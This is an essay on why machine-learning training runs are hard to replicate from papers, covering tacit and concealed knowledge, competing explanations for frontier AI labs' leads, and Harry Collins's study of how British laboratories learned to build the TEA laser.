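# Tacit knowledge and the limits of replicating machine-learning research from papers

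## What a paper says about a training run and what it leaves out

Replication means repeating someone else's work to check that the result appears again. In machine learning, the work is usually a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, and a paper or a company's technical report describes it. A competent outsider who follows that description does not always get the same result. Some of what the outsider lacks is tacit knowledge, which is skill or understanding that people have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or code. Some of it is concealed knowledge, which a team could write down but leaves out for secrecy or lack of space. Both are part of a team's know-how, meaning everything the team can do beyond what its publications enable others to do. The harder this know-how is to recover, the longer the laboratories with the most capable models can keep their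 lead after publishing their advances.

A language model is a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts them at random values and then feeds the model text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, a parameter θ becomes θ − ηg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, a total called the compute. This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Shorter post-training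 stages then shape the model's behaviour and reasoning.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually full record of a training run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models. The company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens (about 2 × 10²³ operations) using 384 Nvidia H100 processors for nearly a month. The team wrote the guide because they think published reports show only what worked. Lewis Tunstall, who leads post-training there, goes further in a lecture abstract, claiming from experience rather than a count that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

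*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured company disclosure by scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models as of May 2025. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had replaced more than half of the questions and made several others stricter.

### The parts of a recipe

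The recipe is the full set of choices that define a run, and Hugging Face thinks the choice of data matters most. Reports on open models usually give the number of tokens and the broad kinds of source, but they tend to omit the filtering rules and the exact proportions. Wan and colleagues found that 13 companies averaged 15% on five questions about their data's properties (size, languages, subject matter, outside access, and whether an outsider could rebuild it), and eight of them scored zero. The proportions matter. When Hugging Face followed a published recommendation to make a quarter of the training text computer code, its model's English test scores fell markedly, and it settled on a tenth.

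The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary size is easy to state (about 128,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3), but the size alone doesn't show how the program splits numbers, among other things. Llama 3 has a separate token for each number from 1 to 999, while most recent tokenizers split numbers into single digits, which helps models learn arithmetic.

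Academic papers describe a model's architecture, its mathematical structure, better than any other part of a training run. But only five of the 13 companies in the index described their architecture in detail, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on any question about the model itself.

Hugging Face compiled a table of lower-level training settings for eight models whose makers publish a lot, so it shows disclosure at its best. For initialization, the choice of random starting values, the table usually gives only a single number for their spread. For Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, the compilers could only write "likely 0.006". Numerical precision, the number of bits the hardware uses for each value, is blank for two models. The table lists the optimizer, the peak learning rate and the learning-rate schedule for all eight. The schedule sets how the rate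 rises at the start of training and falls towards the end.

The reasoning is missing in those last two cases. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, changed the shape of its schedule in each of three model generations, and its reports on the second and third contain no experiments comparing the new shape with the old. A reader who borrows the numbers cannot tell a tuned value from one that somebody picked early and never revisited. A table of final settings also leaves out the alternatives that failed. Hugging Face found that Muon, a newer optimizer, beat the standard AdamW on a 1-billion-parameter model when properly tuned, but went back to AdamW after Muon diverged more often at 3 billion.

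Parallel hardware means the processors and the software that divides the work among them. Authors who describe it tend to give the type and number of chips, but companies mostly keep the software private. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train and run its model.

The gap between what companies announce and what someone replicating their work needs is widest in evaluation. Twelve of the 13 companies published test scores for their models, two published the code and prompts behind the scores, and none disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests. The format of a test can matter as much as its content. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can have the model pick a letter or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the written-out answers. A model early in training may fail in the first format but show some ability in the second.

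The amount of resources spent searching for the final settings gives some idea of how much a finished recipe is worth. Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations, trial runs that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. IBM reported to the index that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million. Of that, $2 million went to searching for hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose and the model does not learn, and the final pretraining run cost the same amount.

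### Why a copy fails

Someone who fails to reproduce a published result may be missing details that were deliberately withheld. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about their data, and that companies may regard their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. Academics have different reasons for withholding code. *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability* (2018) cites a survey of authors in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in which roughly a third had deliberately not released theirs. Their reasons included the lack of professional reward, reluctance to show messy work, and the convention that release is optional.

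Sometimes the authors did not know that a detail mattered. About a trillion tokens into training SmolLM3, Hugging Face noticed that it was scoring below the company's older model at the same point in training, even though the older model had little more than half as many parameters. The loss curve looked fine. The problem was that the software that split each layer between two processors gave both the same random seed, so the two halves of the layer started from correlated values. The team corrected the seeding and started again. They caught the fault only because they had kept intermediate scores from the older model. A team without those scores might well have finished the flawed run and published an honest description of it that didn't mention seeds.

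Other details come only with practice. Earlier in the same project, the engineers switched to a new data-loading program and the loss curve became noisier. Someone remembered a shuffling bug that had produced a similar curve a few years before. The new program was reading long documents straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. The playbook now describes the bug, but the ability to recognize that a curve looks wrong is harder to write down. That ability is closer to what the sociologist Harry Collins, who classifies tacit knowledge by why it goes unsaid, means by the term. Hugging Face calls training a learning-by-doing discipline and thinks a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains yearly, though it supports this with examples rather than measurements.

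Replication can also fail because a team lacks the resources, even if it knows every detail of the original run. SmolLM3, a small model, took 437,760 processor-hours in all. The team may also be unable to get licensed or private data.

The original result may also not have been real. A lucky random seed or a badly tuned baseline (the older method used for comparison) can produce an improvement that the new method did not cause. Hugging Face points out that a fair comparison of optimizers requires a separate search for good settings for each one, which takes a lot of compute, so researchers are tempted to tune only the new one.

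All of these causes look alike from the outside because each lowers the replication's score. Gundersen and Kirkpatrick (2022) complained in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* that the field had no framework linking an experiment's design to its conclusions, which made it harder to trace why a replication failed. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence of tacit knowledge until someone has ruled out the more ordinary explanations.

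### Rerun, reimplementation and matching

Researchers can narrow down why a replication failed by comparing a rerun, which uses the original authors' code and data, with a reimplementation, which uses new code written from the published description. If only the rerun succeeds, the result holds at least in the authors' software, and the problem is most likely in the description or in how the replicators read it.

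A paper and its code can differ by a single line. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) describes a paper in which small networks compute a scale σ and a shift μ and apply them to a layer's output f, giving σ ∘ f + μ. The code first squeezes both σ and μ into the range between 0 and 1. Anyone who reruns the code includes this step without noticing, but anyone who works from the paper builds a layer that can also shift its output downwards, and so in effect tests a different method.

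Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 mismatches between papers and their code, drawn from 72 papers. In 55% of them, the code did something different from what the paper described; in the rest, one of the two lacked a step that the other contained. They found that mismatches arise when the person writing the paper did not write the code or simplified for readability, or when someone changed the code later. Their collection doesn't measure how common the problem is, because they started from complaints on code-sharing sites and published reproduction reports, and kept only the cases they could verify. They also excluded details that authors omit by convention, such as a tiny number added to a denominator to keep a division stable, though these omissions could cause problems for a novice.

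Figures on how often this happens are harder to find. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), a study of bioinformatics software, cites a survey of software-engineering papers in which only 13.3% had no reproducibility problems. The survey covers a different field from machine learning, and a paper with such a problem may still be reproducible.

Matching a result by another method is different from either kind of copying. When OpenAI kept its code-writing model Codex closed, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow assembled their own dataset and trained StarCoder as an open counterpart. A project like that can show that others are able to achieve the same ability, but not whether OpenAI's paper was sufficient, because the builders were free to ignore it. Matching may still matter more than copying for whether leads last, because a rival needs a model as good as the leader's, however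 it is trained.

### Twelve open choices

Suppose a paper leaves twelve yes-or-no choices unspecified and each trial costs $1,000. Trying all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations would cost about $4.1 million. Someone who has worked in the original laboratory and knows nine of the answers would have only 2³ = 8 combinations to try, at a total cost of $8,000.

The calculation assumes that the copier must test whole combinations. Suppose instead that the choices do not interact, so that each adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the others are:

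score = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₂x₁₂, where each x is 0 or 1.

A researcher can now measure all the effects with one run that sets all twelve choices to "no", then one run for each choice switched to "yes". These thirteen runs cost $13,000. The insider needs only four runs, so knowing the nine facts saves $9,000.

Between these extremes, the choices might interact only in pairs. Twelve choices make 66 pairs, so there are 79 unknowns (one baseline, 12 individual effects and 66 pair effects). If the measurements had no noise, 79 well-chosen runs would be enough to determine them, at a cost of $79,000 rather than $4 million. Know-how becomes very expensive to replace when many choices have to be right together, as with a combination lock.

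Real training seems to fall between these extremes. Hugging Face warns that components often interact in nonlinear ways, and some pairs clearly do. If the batch (the amount of text processed between updates) grows by a factor of k, the learning rate should grow by about √k, so someone who changes only one of them may reject a good setting. But the Hugging Face team itself tested one change at a time, kept what helped, and produced a competitive model. DeepSeek also found that a broad range of learning rates and batch sizes did nearly as well as the best. In both cases, the number of runs needed seems closer to thirteen than to 4,096, though Hugging Face started from a well-proven design.

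The amount of compute a trial needs is less certain than the example implies. One of Hugging Face's standard small ablations took about a day and a half on eight processors, and the main run used about 960 times as much compute. Small trials are good for ruling out harmful changes but less reliable for confirming helpful ones. If a choice shows its effect only near full scale, someone replicating the work may be unable to afford even thirteen runs.

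The example also assumes that the person copying the run knows which twelve choices are open. The seeding of SmolLM3's processors would not have been on the list, so searching among those twelve would not have corrected it.

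## Four accounts of why leading AI laboratories stay ahead

Rival laboratories face the same search as anyone else who works from a paper, but these companies have far more money for it. Even so, only a handful have reached the frontier, meaning they make the most capable models at a given date. People in and around the industry explain this in four ways. The advantage may lie in the combined skill of whole teams, or in a few secrets that one person could take elsewhere. It may be short-lived, because a competent rival can reproduce whatever it has read or even heard about. Or the leaders may have more compute.

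Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former vice president of research at OpenAI, has defended three of these explanations at different times. He has a stake in the answer, since his company sells AI models and he campaigns for controls on chip exports. Most others who have commented have a stake too, so their statements are more useful for setting out the possibilities than for choosing between them.

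### Know-how lives in teams

In August 2025, Stripe cofounder John Collison asked Amodei on his podcast, Cheeky Pint, how an AI company can keep its lead when its staff can take what they know to a competitor. Amodei replied that a simple idea, such as a small change to the transformer (the architecture behind most language models), soon becomes known or occurs to someone else. But he thinks that as the field matures, the advantage comes more from know-how and the ability to build complex things. Some methods are hard to engineer and others are merely tedious, so a company that already has them working is ahead. Because many people share this knowledge, it is harder to leak than an idea, and Amodei considers it much easier to defend.

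OpenAI engineers described work of this kind in April 2025, when they discussed how they had trained GPT-4.5, a much larger successor to GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated extracts from the conversation, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the software setup they had used for GPT-4 would not have been enough. No single cluster of processors was big enough either, so they had to spread the run over several. They also had to bring many separate pieces of work together in a short time and judge which warning signs to take seriously. About half the time, something that looked really bad turned out to be fine, but they refused to ignore a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps.

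In the classic example of tacit knowledge, Collins found that no laboratory had managed to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser, from written sources alone. If AI training is similar, a company should worry most about losing people. Amodei called retention one of the most important protections and said that Anthropic's was the highest of any AI company. He also said that Anthropic tells its staff secrets only when they need to know them, which makes more sense for protecting ideas that can be stated briefly than for protecting a team's ability to work together.

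Some of what Amodei counts as know-how is secret rather than tacit. Once a company has implemented a difficult method, a thief could copy the code. The thief's employer would then need people who understood the code well enough to adapt it to other hardware. The company's remaining protection depends on how hard it is to adapt the code.

### A few compact secrets matter most

Five months before the podcast, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the industry had "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government to help protect AI companies from industrial espionage, which he thought might already be succeeding.

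Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in Situational Awareness (2024), a series of essays on the race to build human-level AI. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. If the American laboratories kept two years of that progress to themselves, a rival would need ten times their compute to match them, and after four years a hundred times. This ratio between the compute two developers need for the same result is a compute-efficiency factor. Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, so one year of leaked progress would cancel the controls' effect.

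In his view, rivals had stayed close until then because the laboratories used to publish almost everything. By 2024, the leaders had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected the gaps to widen unless the secrets leaked, which he thought they would. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, he wrote, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He quoted a US indictment that describes how a Google employee pasted source code into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account.

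Aschenbrenner also compared AI laboratories to quantitative trading firms. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would be enough for them to destroy their firm's advantage, and he believed that many AI secrets were just as easy to pass on. He gave a historical example of an even smaller secret. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi withheld his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no published figure to check against, turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed their bomb project.

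The comparison with trading is weaker than it seems, because a trading strategy can lose its value as soon as a competitor starts to use it, whereas a laboratory that hears about a training method still has to make it work in its own software. Aschenbrenner himself thought that many employees need to know the basic idea of a breakthrough, but only dozens need to know its key implementation details.

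### Publication, or just the news, is enough

*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, May 2023) reproduces a leaked memo by a Google researcher, whom Fortune (2023) identified as the senior engineer Luke Sernau. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce". Its researchers regularly left for other companies, so he assumed that those companies knew everything Google knew. He also wrote that institutions around the world were building on each other's work and trying far more ideas than Google could. He claimed that open projects were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

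That comparison leaves out most of the cost. The cheap projects mainly fine-tuned LLaMA, meaning they gave it a little extra training. Meta had paid for the original training, and the model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) had leaked in March 2023. One project, Vicuna, also learned from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Sernau himself called retraining a model from scratch "the hard path". His timeline does include one better example of what a team can do with published methods. Cerebras, a chip company, trained GPT-3-style models from scratch, and he wrote that they easily outperformed earlier copies of GPT-3. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he disagreed with the memo's conclusions, though he hadn't read it in detail (*That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*).

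OpenAI's Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought that retraining GPT-4 would now take only five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He meant people inside OpenAI, with its software, data and processors. He cited GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's quality that a much smaller team had trained using a lot of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research. The estimate therefore gives an idea of how much labour a laboratory saves once it has solved a problem, but it is a poor guide to what ten outsiders could do.

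His colleague Daniel Selsam said that finding out that someone else has done something makes it "immensely easier", and this applies to outsiders too. In the example of the twelve open choices, a team that heard the news would know that the search was worth the effort, so it would be less likely to give up after the first hundred failures, even though it still wouldn't know which of the 4,096 combinations works. Even a vague announcement may also rule out whole families of methods.

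### Compute decides

In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still believed his 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever new techniques don't matter very much and only a few things do. He listed seven: the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that still works at very large scale, and two factors that keep the calculation numerically stable. As support, he said that pretraining had kept improving predictably with scale, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, now seemed to do the same.

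Amodei had set out the economic side of the argument at the Council on Foreign Relations. Better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year, he said, but spending on models rises about tenfold. Whoever has more chips can still make a better model, however good the algorithms get. On these figures, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's current model after log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, by which time the leader would have a better one. Amodei therefore thought that the success of DeepSeek, which had just alarmed Washington, strengthened the case for export controls.

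His own figures still leave a large role for technique. A tenfold increase in spending is one order of magnitude and a fourfold saving is about 0.6 of one, so better algorithms would account for almost two-fifths of the combined yearly growth. Compute can decide who leads only if all the serious competitors get these algorithmic gains at about the same time, which depends on their being able to copy each other's methods fairly easily. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is roughly what happens, and remarked to Amodei that very few technologies spread as fast as algorithmic progress in AI.

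Skill can also affect several items on Amodei's list. Two teams with the same processors could differ a great deal in how well they filter data or keep a run stable. The OpenAI engineers quoted in *GPT 4.5* said that compute had largely limited their research up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 data had become the tighter limit in some respects. When Amodei explained to Patel why he expected only three or four major AI companies, he mentioned expertise as well as capital. An investor who put $100 billion into a newcomer would also be betting that it could do what the existing companies had learned to do.

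### How Amodei's two statements fit together

When Collison reminded Amodei of his remark about $100 million secrets, Amodei agreed that some secrets were like that but said that know-how was becoming more important. Both claims can be true, because a secret can be worth $100 million without protecting a lead for long.

If a few lines of code reduce the compute for a training run by 10%, they save $100 million on a run that costs $1 billion. The idea may be simple, and its value comes from the size of the run. A thief could use it almost immediately, which is why it matters for espionage, but a rival might also think of it within six months. By contrast, someone who stole a description of how to keep several clusters working together for months would still need the software and people who had done similar work.

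The theft of a secret could therefore cost a company $100 million this year, even if that secret doesn't explain why the company leads every year. To stay ahead through compact secrets alone, the company would have to keep finding new ones before its rivals did, and skill at finding them is itself a form of know-how.

Amodei's view of compute is also compatible with the other two, because it is mainly about why models improve over time. If every leading laboratory buys more processors each year, compute could explain most of the progress, and skill or secrets could explain which laboratory is slightly ahead.

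### What each account predicts

The four accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when a rival gains one thing and still lacks the others.

| Main source of the lead | Outsiders with only the paper | One important method leaks | Researchers change employer | A rival has equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team know-how | Often fail, even when the paper is thorough | Rivals gain little | A group takes much more with it than one person does | It stays behind until its team has enough practice |
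| Compact secrets | Fail if the paper omits the secret | Rivals catch up quickly | One well-informed person is enough | It stays behind until it learns or finds the secrets |
| Results that are easy to copy | Succeed after a moderate search | Rivals save a little time | New staff speed up the work but aren't essential | It soon catches up |
| Compute | Succeed at small scale and fall short at the frontier | Rivals gain little without more chips | They achieve little without enough chips | It draws level |

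When researchers replicate a result from the paper alone, they show that the paper left out nothing essential to it. A failed replication is harder to interpret because its possible causes look alike from the outside. Small experiments that anyone can afford rule out a lack of processors as the cause, but they also avoid the problems that appear only in very large runs.

How much one leak matters depends on whether a laboratory's lead comes from many small gains or one large one. In the GPT-4.5 conversation, an OpenAI researcher expected future progress in data efficiency to come from stacking improvements of "10% here, 20% there". If a laboratory had five gains of 10% and five of 20%, and they multiplied, its total advantage would be 1.1⁵ × 1.2⁵ ≈ 4. A rival that learned one of them would improve by 20% at most, whereas one leak would close the gap if a single method provided the whole factor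 of four. An MIT study of developers' "secret sauce" and a RAND report on algorithmic insights both bear on which case is more realistic.

People who change employers are useful evidence because they can take their memories but should leave the code and processors behind. The number who move together matters most. If one recruit is enough to transfer a method, a single person could probably hold the necessary knowledge, whereas a new company that succeeds only when it hires most of a team probably needed knowledge spread across its members. However, famous researchers also attract investors, so a company they start may catch up because it can afford a lot of compute.

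Comparing rivals with equal compute would be the most direct way to separate the effect of compute from that of other factors, but outsiders seldom know how much compute a laboratory has. Even Amodei's description of DeepSeek at the Council on Foreign Relations was unclear. He said that it had roughly as many chips as American companies, and soon afterwards that it had a relatively small amount of compute, apparently compared with the data centres those companies were planning. The cost of the final run doesn't allow a fair comparison either, because it excludes the ablations.

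Leaks and independent discovery are especially hard to tell apart. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would reach China within one to two years because of poor security. If a Chinese laboratory matches an unpublished American method within that time, it may have stolen the method, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out after hearing that it was possible.

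## The TEA laser and what written instructions failed to carry

The idea that people and teams hold know-how owes much to a study of a laser. Harry Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that in 1970, as a master's student in sociology at the University of Essex, he was looking for a dissertation topic in the university's laboratories when he met physicists trying to build a new kind of laser. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the design spread from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to the British laboratories that wanted it.

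### An even current in dense gas

In a gas laser, an electric current raises the gas molecules to a higher energy. Light of the right wavelength then makes the molecules release that energy as more light of the same kind, and mirrors at the two ends send the light back and forth through the gas, amplifying it further. At higher pressure, more molecules fit into the same space, so the laser can produce more power. Many laboratories were trying to raise the pressure in the late 1960s, but by early 1970 only the Canadian laboratory had got above about half an atmosphere.

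The difficulty was getting the current to spread evenly through the gas. Above a few torr (an atmosphere is 760 torr), the current usually collapses into an arc, a thin channel like a small lightning bolt. The gas in the channel heats up and conducts better than the gas around it, so it draws even more of the current, and most of the gas gets no energy.

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". The inventors sent the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to build up. The voltage needed to drive a current through gas rises with both the pressure and the distance between the electrodes, so the shorter path kept the voltage manageable. In a tube a metre long and two centimetres wide, current sent across the tube travels only a fiftieth as far as current sent along it.

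The first version was the pin-bar laser, named after its electrodes. In the second, the double-discharge laser, a small preliminary discharge prepares the gas for the main pulse. Its developers discovered it by accident. They had replaced the pins with fins, which didn't work very well, and then put trigger wires near the fins to make the electric field less uniform. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had expected. One physicist told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how these lasers worked.

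The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already have. Someone who had built a pin-bar laser before could make another in a few days, although the double-discharge type might take several weeks to machine. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain the failures Collins found.

### Seven British laboratories

The inventors worked at a defence research laboratory that Collins calls Origin. They first ran the laser early in 1968 and had a more sophisticated version by autumn, but both stayed classified for two years. In late 1969 they submitted an article, which the journal rejected after a referee found it not particularly interesting. Origin then held a news conference. Most British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* on 22 January 1970. The first article in a formal journal appeared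 that June.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government, including a defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon. He found them by asking each group to name others, which can miss people who work alone, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications to the Science Research Council, which funded research, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list.

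Collins interviewed people at all seven laboratories, usually with a tour and a lot of technical discussion, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He counted the skill as acquired if the laser worked. This was hard to dispute, because a working TEA laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins told Physics Today that he had meant to study gravitational-wave detectors in the same way but couldn't, because physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything. Machine-learning replications fall somewhere between these cases, because they produce a score but people can still disagree about the test behind it.

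Collins's dissertation compared learning to build the laser with learning a language. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says he had never heard the term "tacit knowledge" until a referee told him it was what his paper was about.

### Visits, telephone calls and moves of staff

By the time Collins published his study, about thirteen papers a quarter were citing Origin's original article. Several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. Scientists used the literature mainly to keep up with what others had done, though they usually found out sooner by word of mouth at conferences.

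The note in *New Scientist* was the exception. The inventors had built their first laser despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work, and the note let British physicists know that it did. Eighteen months later, seven laboratories were working on the laser. The news got these groups started, which fits Daniel Selsam's point about hearing that a thing is possible, but they still had to learn how to build the laser.

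Groups learned to build a TEA laser from laboratories that already had one. Collins drew the main transfers as a network of twelve links, four of which involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a visiting fellowship or a student placement. The rest depended on visits and telephone calls. Often a group would come home from a visit, build a laser that didn't work, and then go back or telephone with more questions.

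Most of the links grew out of existing relationships. Six followed earlier exchanges about other matters, such as electronics or other types of laser, and five more involved direct or indirect acquaintance. In one case, a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. Only one group made contact simply by writing a letter. That link seemed likely to break at first, but the group later strengthened it by placing students at the source laboratory.

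The British laboratories learned a lot from Grimbledon and very little from each other. Part of the reason was that in eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six laboratories, neither group had heard of the other's work on the laser. But when Collins supplied the names, nobody made contact. He later told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and it didn't follow that up either. He put this down mainly to competition, because the smaller groups feared that better-equipped ones would take their ideas and move faster. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to have little to lose by helping.

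Helping took time, though. Grimbledon became harder to reach as it received more enquiries, and one of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development programme for a year.

Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. In *Changing Order* (1985), quoted in course notes titled *Collins*, he reported as a general finding that no scientist succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built the laser. Even when the informant had built one and seemed to speak freely, a learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and some never did. Learners could not tell whether they had picked up the skill until they tried to use it.

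If the rule about middle men held generally, it would matter a great deal for AI laboratories, because even a well-briefed manager could pass little know-how to a rival. But the 1974 paper describes only two cases in which learning through a middle man failed. Groups that could choose their teachers also had reason to go to people with working lasers, so few may have tried learning from anyone else.

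### The lead, the transformer and the banister rail

The study's best-known detail concerns the wire lead that carries the charge for each pulse from a capacitor to the top electrode. Collins explained to Physics Today that people who had only a circuit diagram stood the capacitor on the bench because it was big and heavy, which made the lead too long. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a complicated metal framework to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

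On a circuit diagram, a connecting wire is just a line, and its length means nothing. A real wire has inductance, which means that it resists changes in the current, and a longer wire has more of it. If a capacitor with capacitance C, charged to a voltage V, discharges through an inductance L with little resistance, then

pulse length ≈ π√(LC) and peak current ≈ V√(C/L).

A lead that quadruples the total inductance therefore doubles the length of the pulse and halves its peak. The TEA design depends on the pulse ending before an arc can build up, so a lead of the wrong length could ruin an otherwise correct laser. As with the seeding of SmolLM3's processors, a reader had no reason to see the length of the lead as a choice.

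Some builders got the lead short enough by copying an existing laser, without knowing that the lead's inductance mattered. The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), objects that it's hard to call this tacit knowledge when nobody seems to have known anything about the lead.

Thornton's objection is about the definition of knowledge, but it also has a practical side. People who copy an object closely enough also copy features its makers never noticed, just as rerunning the authors' code keeps every default setting. So some of what builders gained from their visits was a good look at the machine. A photograph might have shown the short lead, but Collins thought that laboratories had an unspoken rule against visitors taking them.

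Only an expert would notice some other details. A spokesman at Origin told Collins that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought was quite insignificant. He could see this only because of his previous experience. A visitor without that experience could have inspected the laser closely and still chosen the wrong transformer for their own.

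Builders had trouble with the electrodes because they took the instructions too seriously. One double-discharge design used electrodes with a Rogowski profile, a curve that keeps the electric field from becoming too strong at the edges. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory could not make electrodes that precise. Another British group had cut the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that talking to the other British group could have saved about six months and £2,000, as much as the equipment for a whole laser might cost.

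Here the written information was correct but omitted how much error the design could tolerate. A machine-learning paper can mislead in the same way if it gives a learning rate to three digits without the range of values that would also work.

In the last case, a British group that was new to the field and not part of the sample built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy failed, and the group gave up without finding out why. An unnoticed detail such as the lead could have been responsible, but the original may also have been unreliable. Another scientist told Collins that laboratories rarely demonstrated their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five, and nobody could predict which day. If this design was equally unreliable and each day was independent, even a perfect copy would fail three days in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51),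 and ten days in a row about one time in ten.

Copying one's own work could also be difficult. Thornton describes a scientist who had built one working laser and wanted a second. Although the scientist had explicit instructions and a very limited task, Thornton writes that Collins found a "surprising difficulty".

### Secrecy, detailed instructions and a small sample

Some of the papers were deliberately inadequate. Collins had no doubt that scientists wrote at least the early articles almost solely to claim priority, and some of his interviewees thought these articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. A member of Origin told him that authors always publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it.

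Scientists could also withhold information from visitors without seeming secretive. Some showed only part of their equipment. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about the most important details. Collins got people to admit this only by questioning them closely on technical points. One said that he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". What these scientists withheld was concealed knowledge, so failures that resulted from withholding it do not show that the skill could not be put into words.

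Collins came to accept much of this. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that a lot of the laser builders' knowledge was tacit "for no deep reason", a category that includes secrets and things an expert doesn't realize the other person needs to hear. In 1974 he had made a stronger claim, that all knowledge depends partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate. He gave the example of algebra students, who learn that x usually means the same thing in chalk as in print, though no list of its past uses could fully guide their next use of it. The laser cases don't show this. Once somebody knew that the lead mattered, "keep it short" was easy to write down. The hard part was finding out that it mattered. The spokesman at Origin had the ability to do that, and this ability is a better candidate for knowledge that is hard to write down.

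A fairer test of written instructions would use an article whose authors held nothing back. Collins knew of one, recently published in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*. It contained scale drawings, photographs, electrical layouts, instructions for making a tool to shape the electrodes, and even manufacturers' part numbers. Staff at an American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, and they first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have an outside firm do the machining. They had evidently learned something useful, though careful engineers might have called even if the article were complete. They had not finished the laser when Collins published.

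His later summaries of the evidence are stronger. He told Physics Today that there was "very good information" in the journals and that everyone who relied on it failed. He says in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, as quoted in Commoncog's blog post *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, that the insufficient papers included some with machining instructions and part numbers. He may have learned after 1974 that the American attempt had failed. The original paper supports the narrower claim that incomplete articles were not enough and that the first people to use a thorough one still wanted to speak to its authors.

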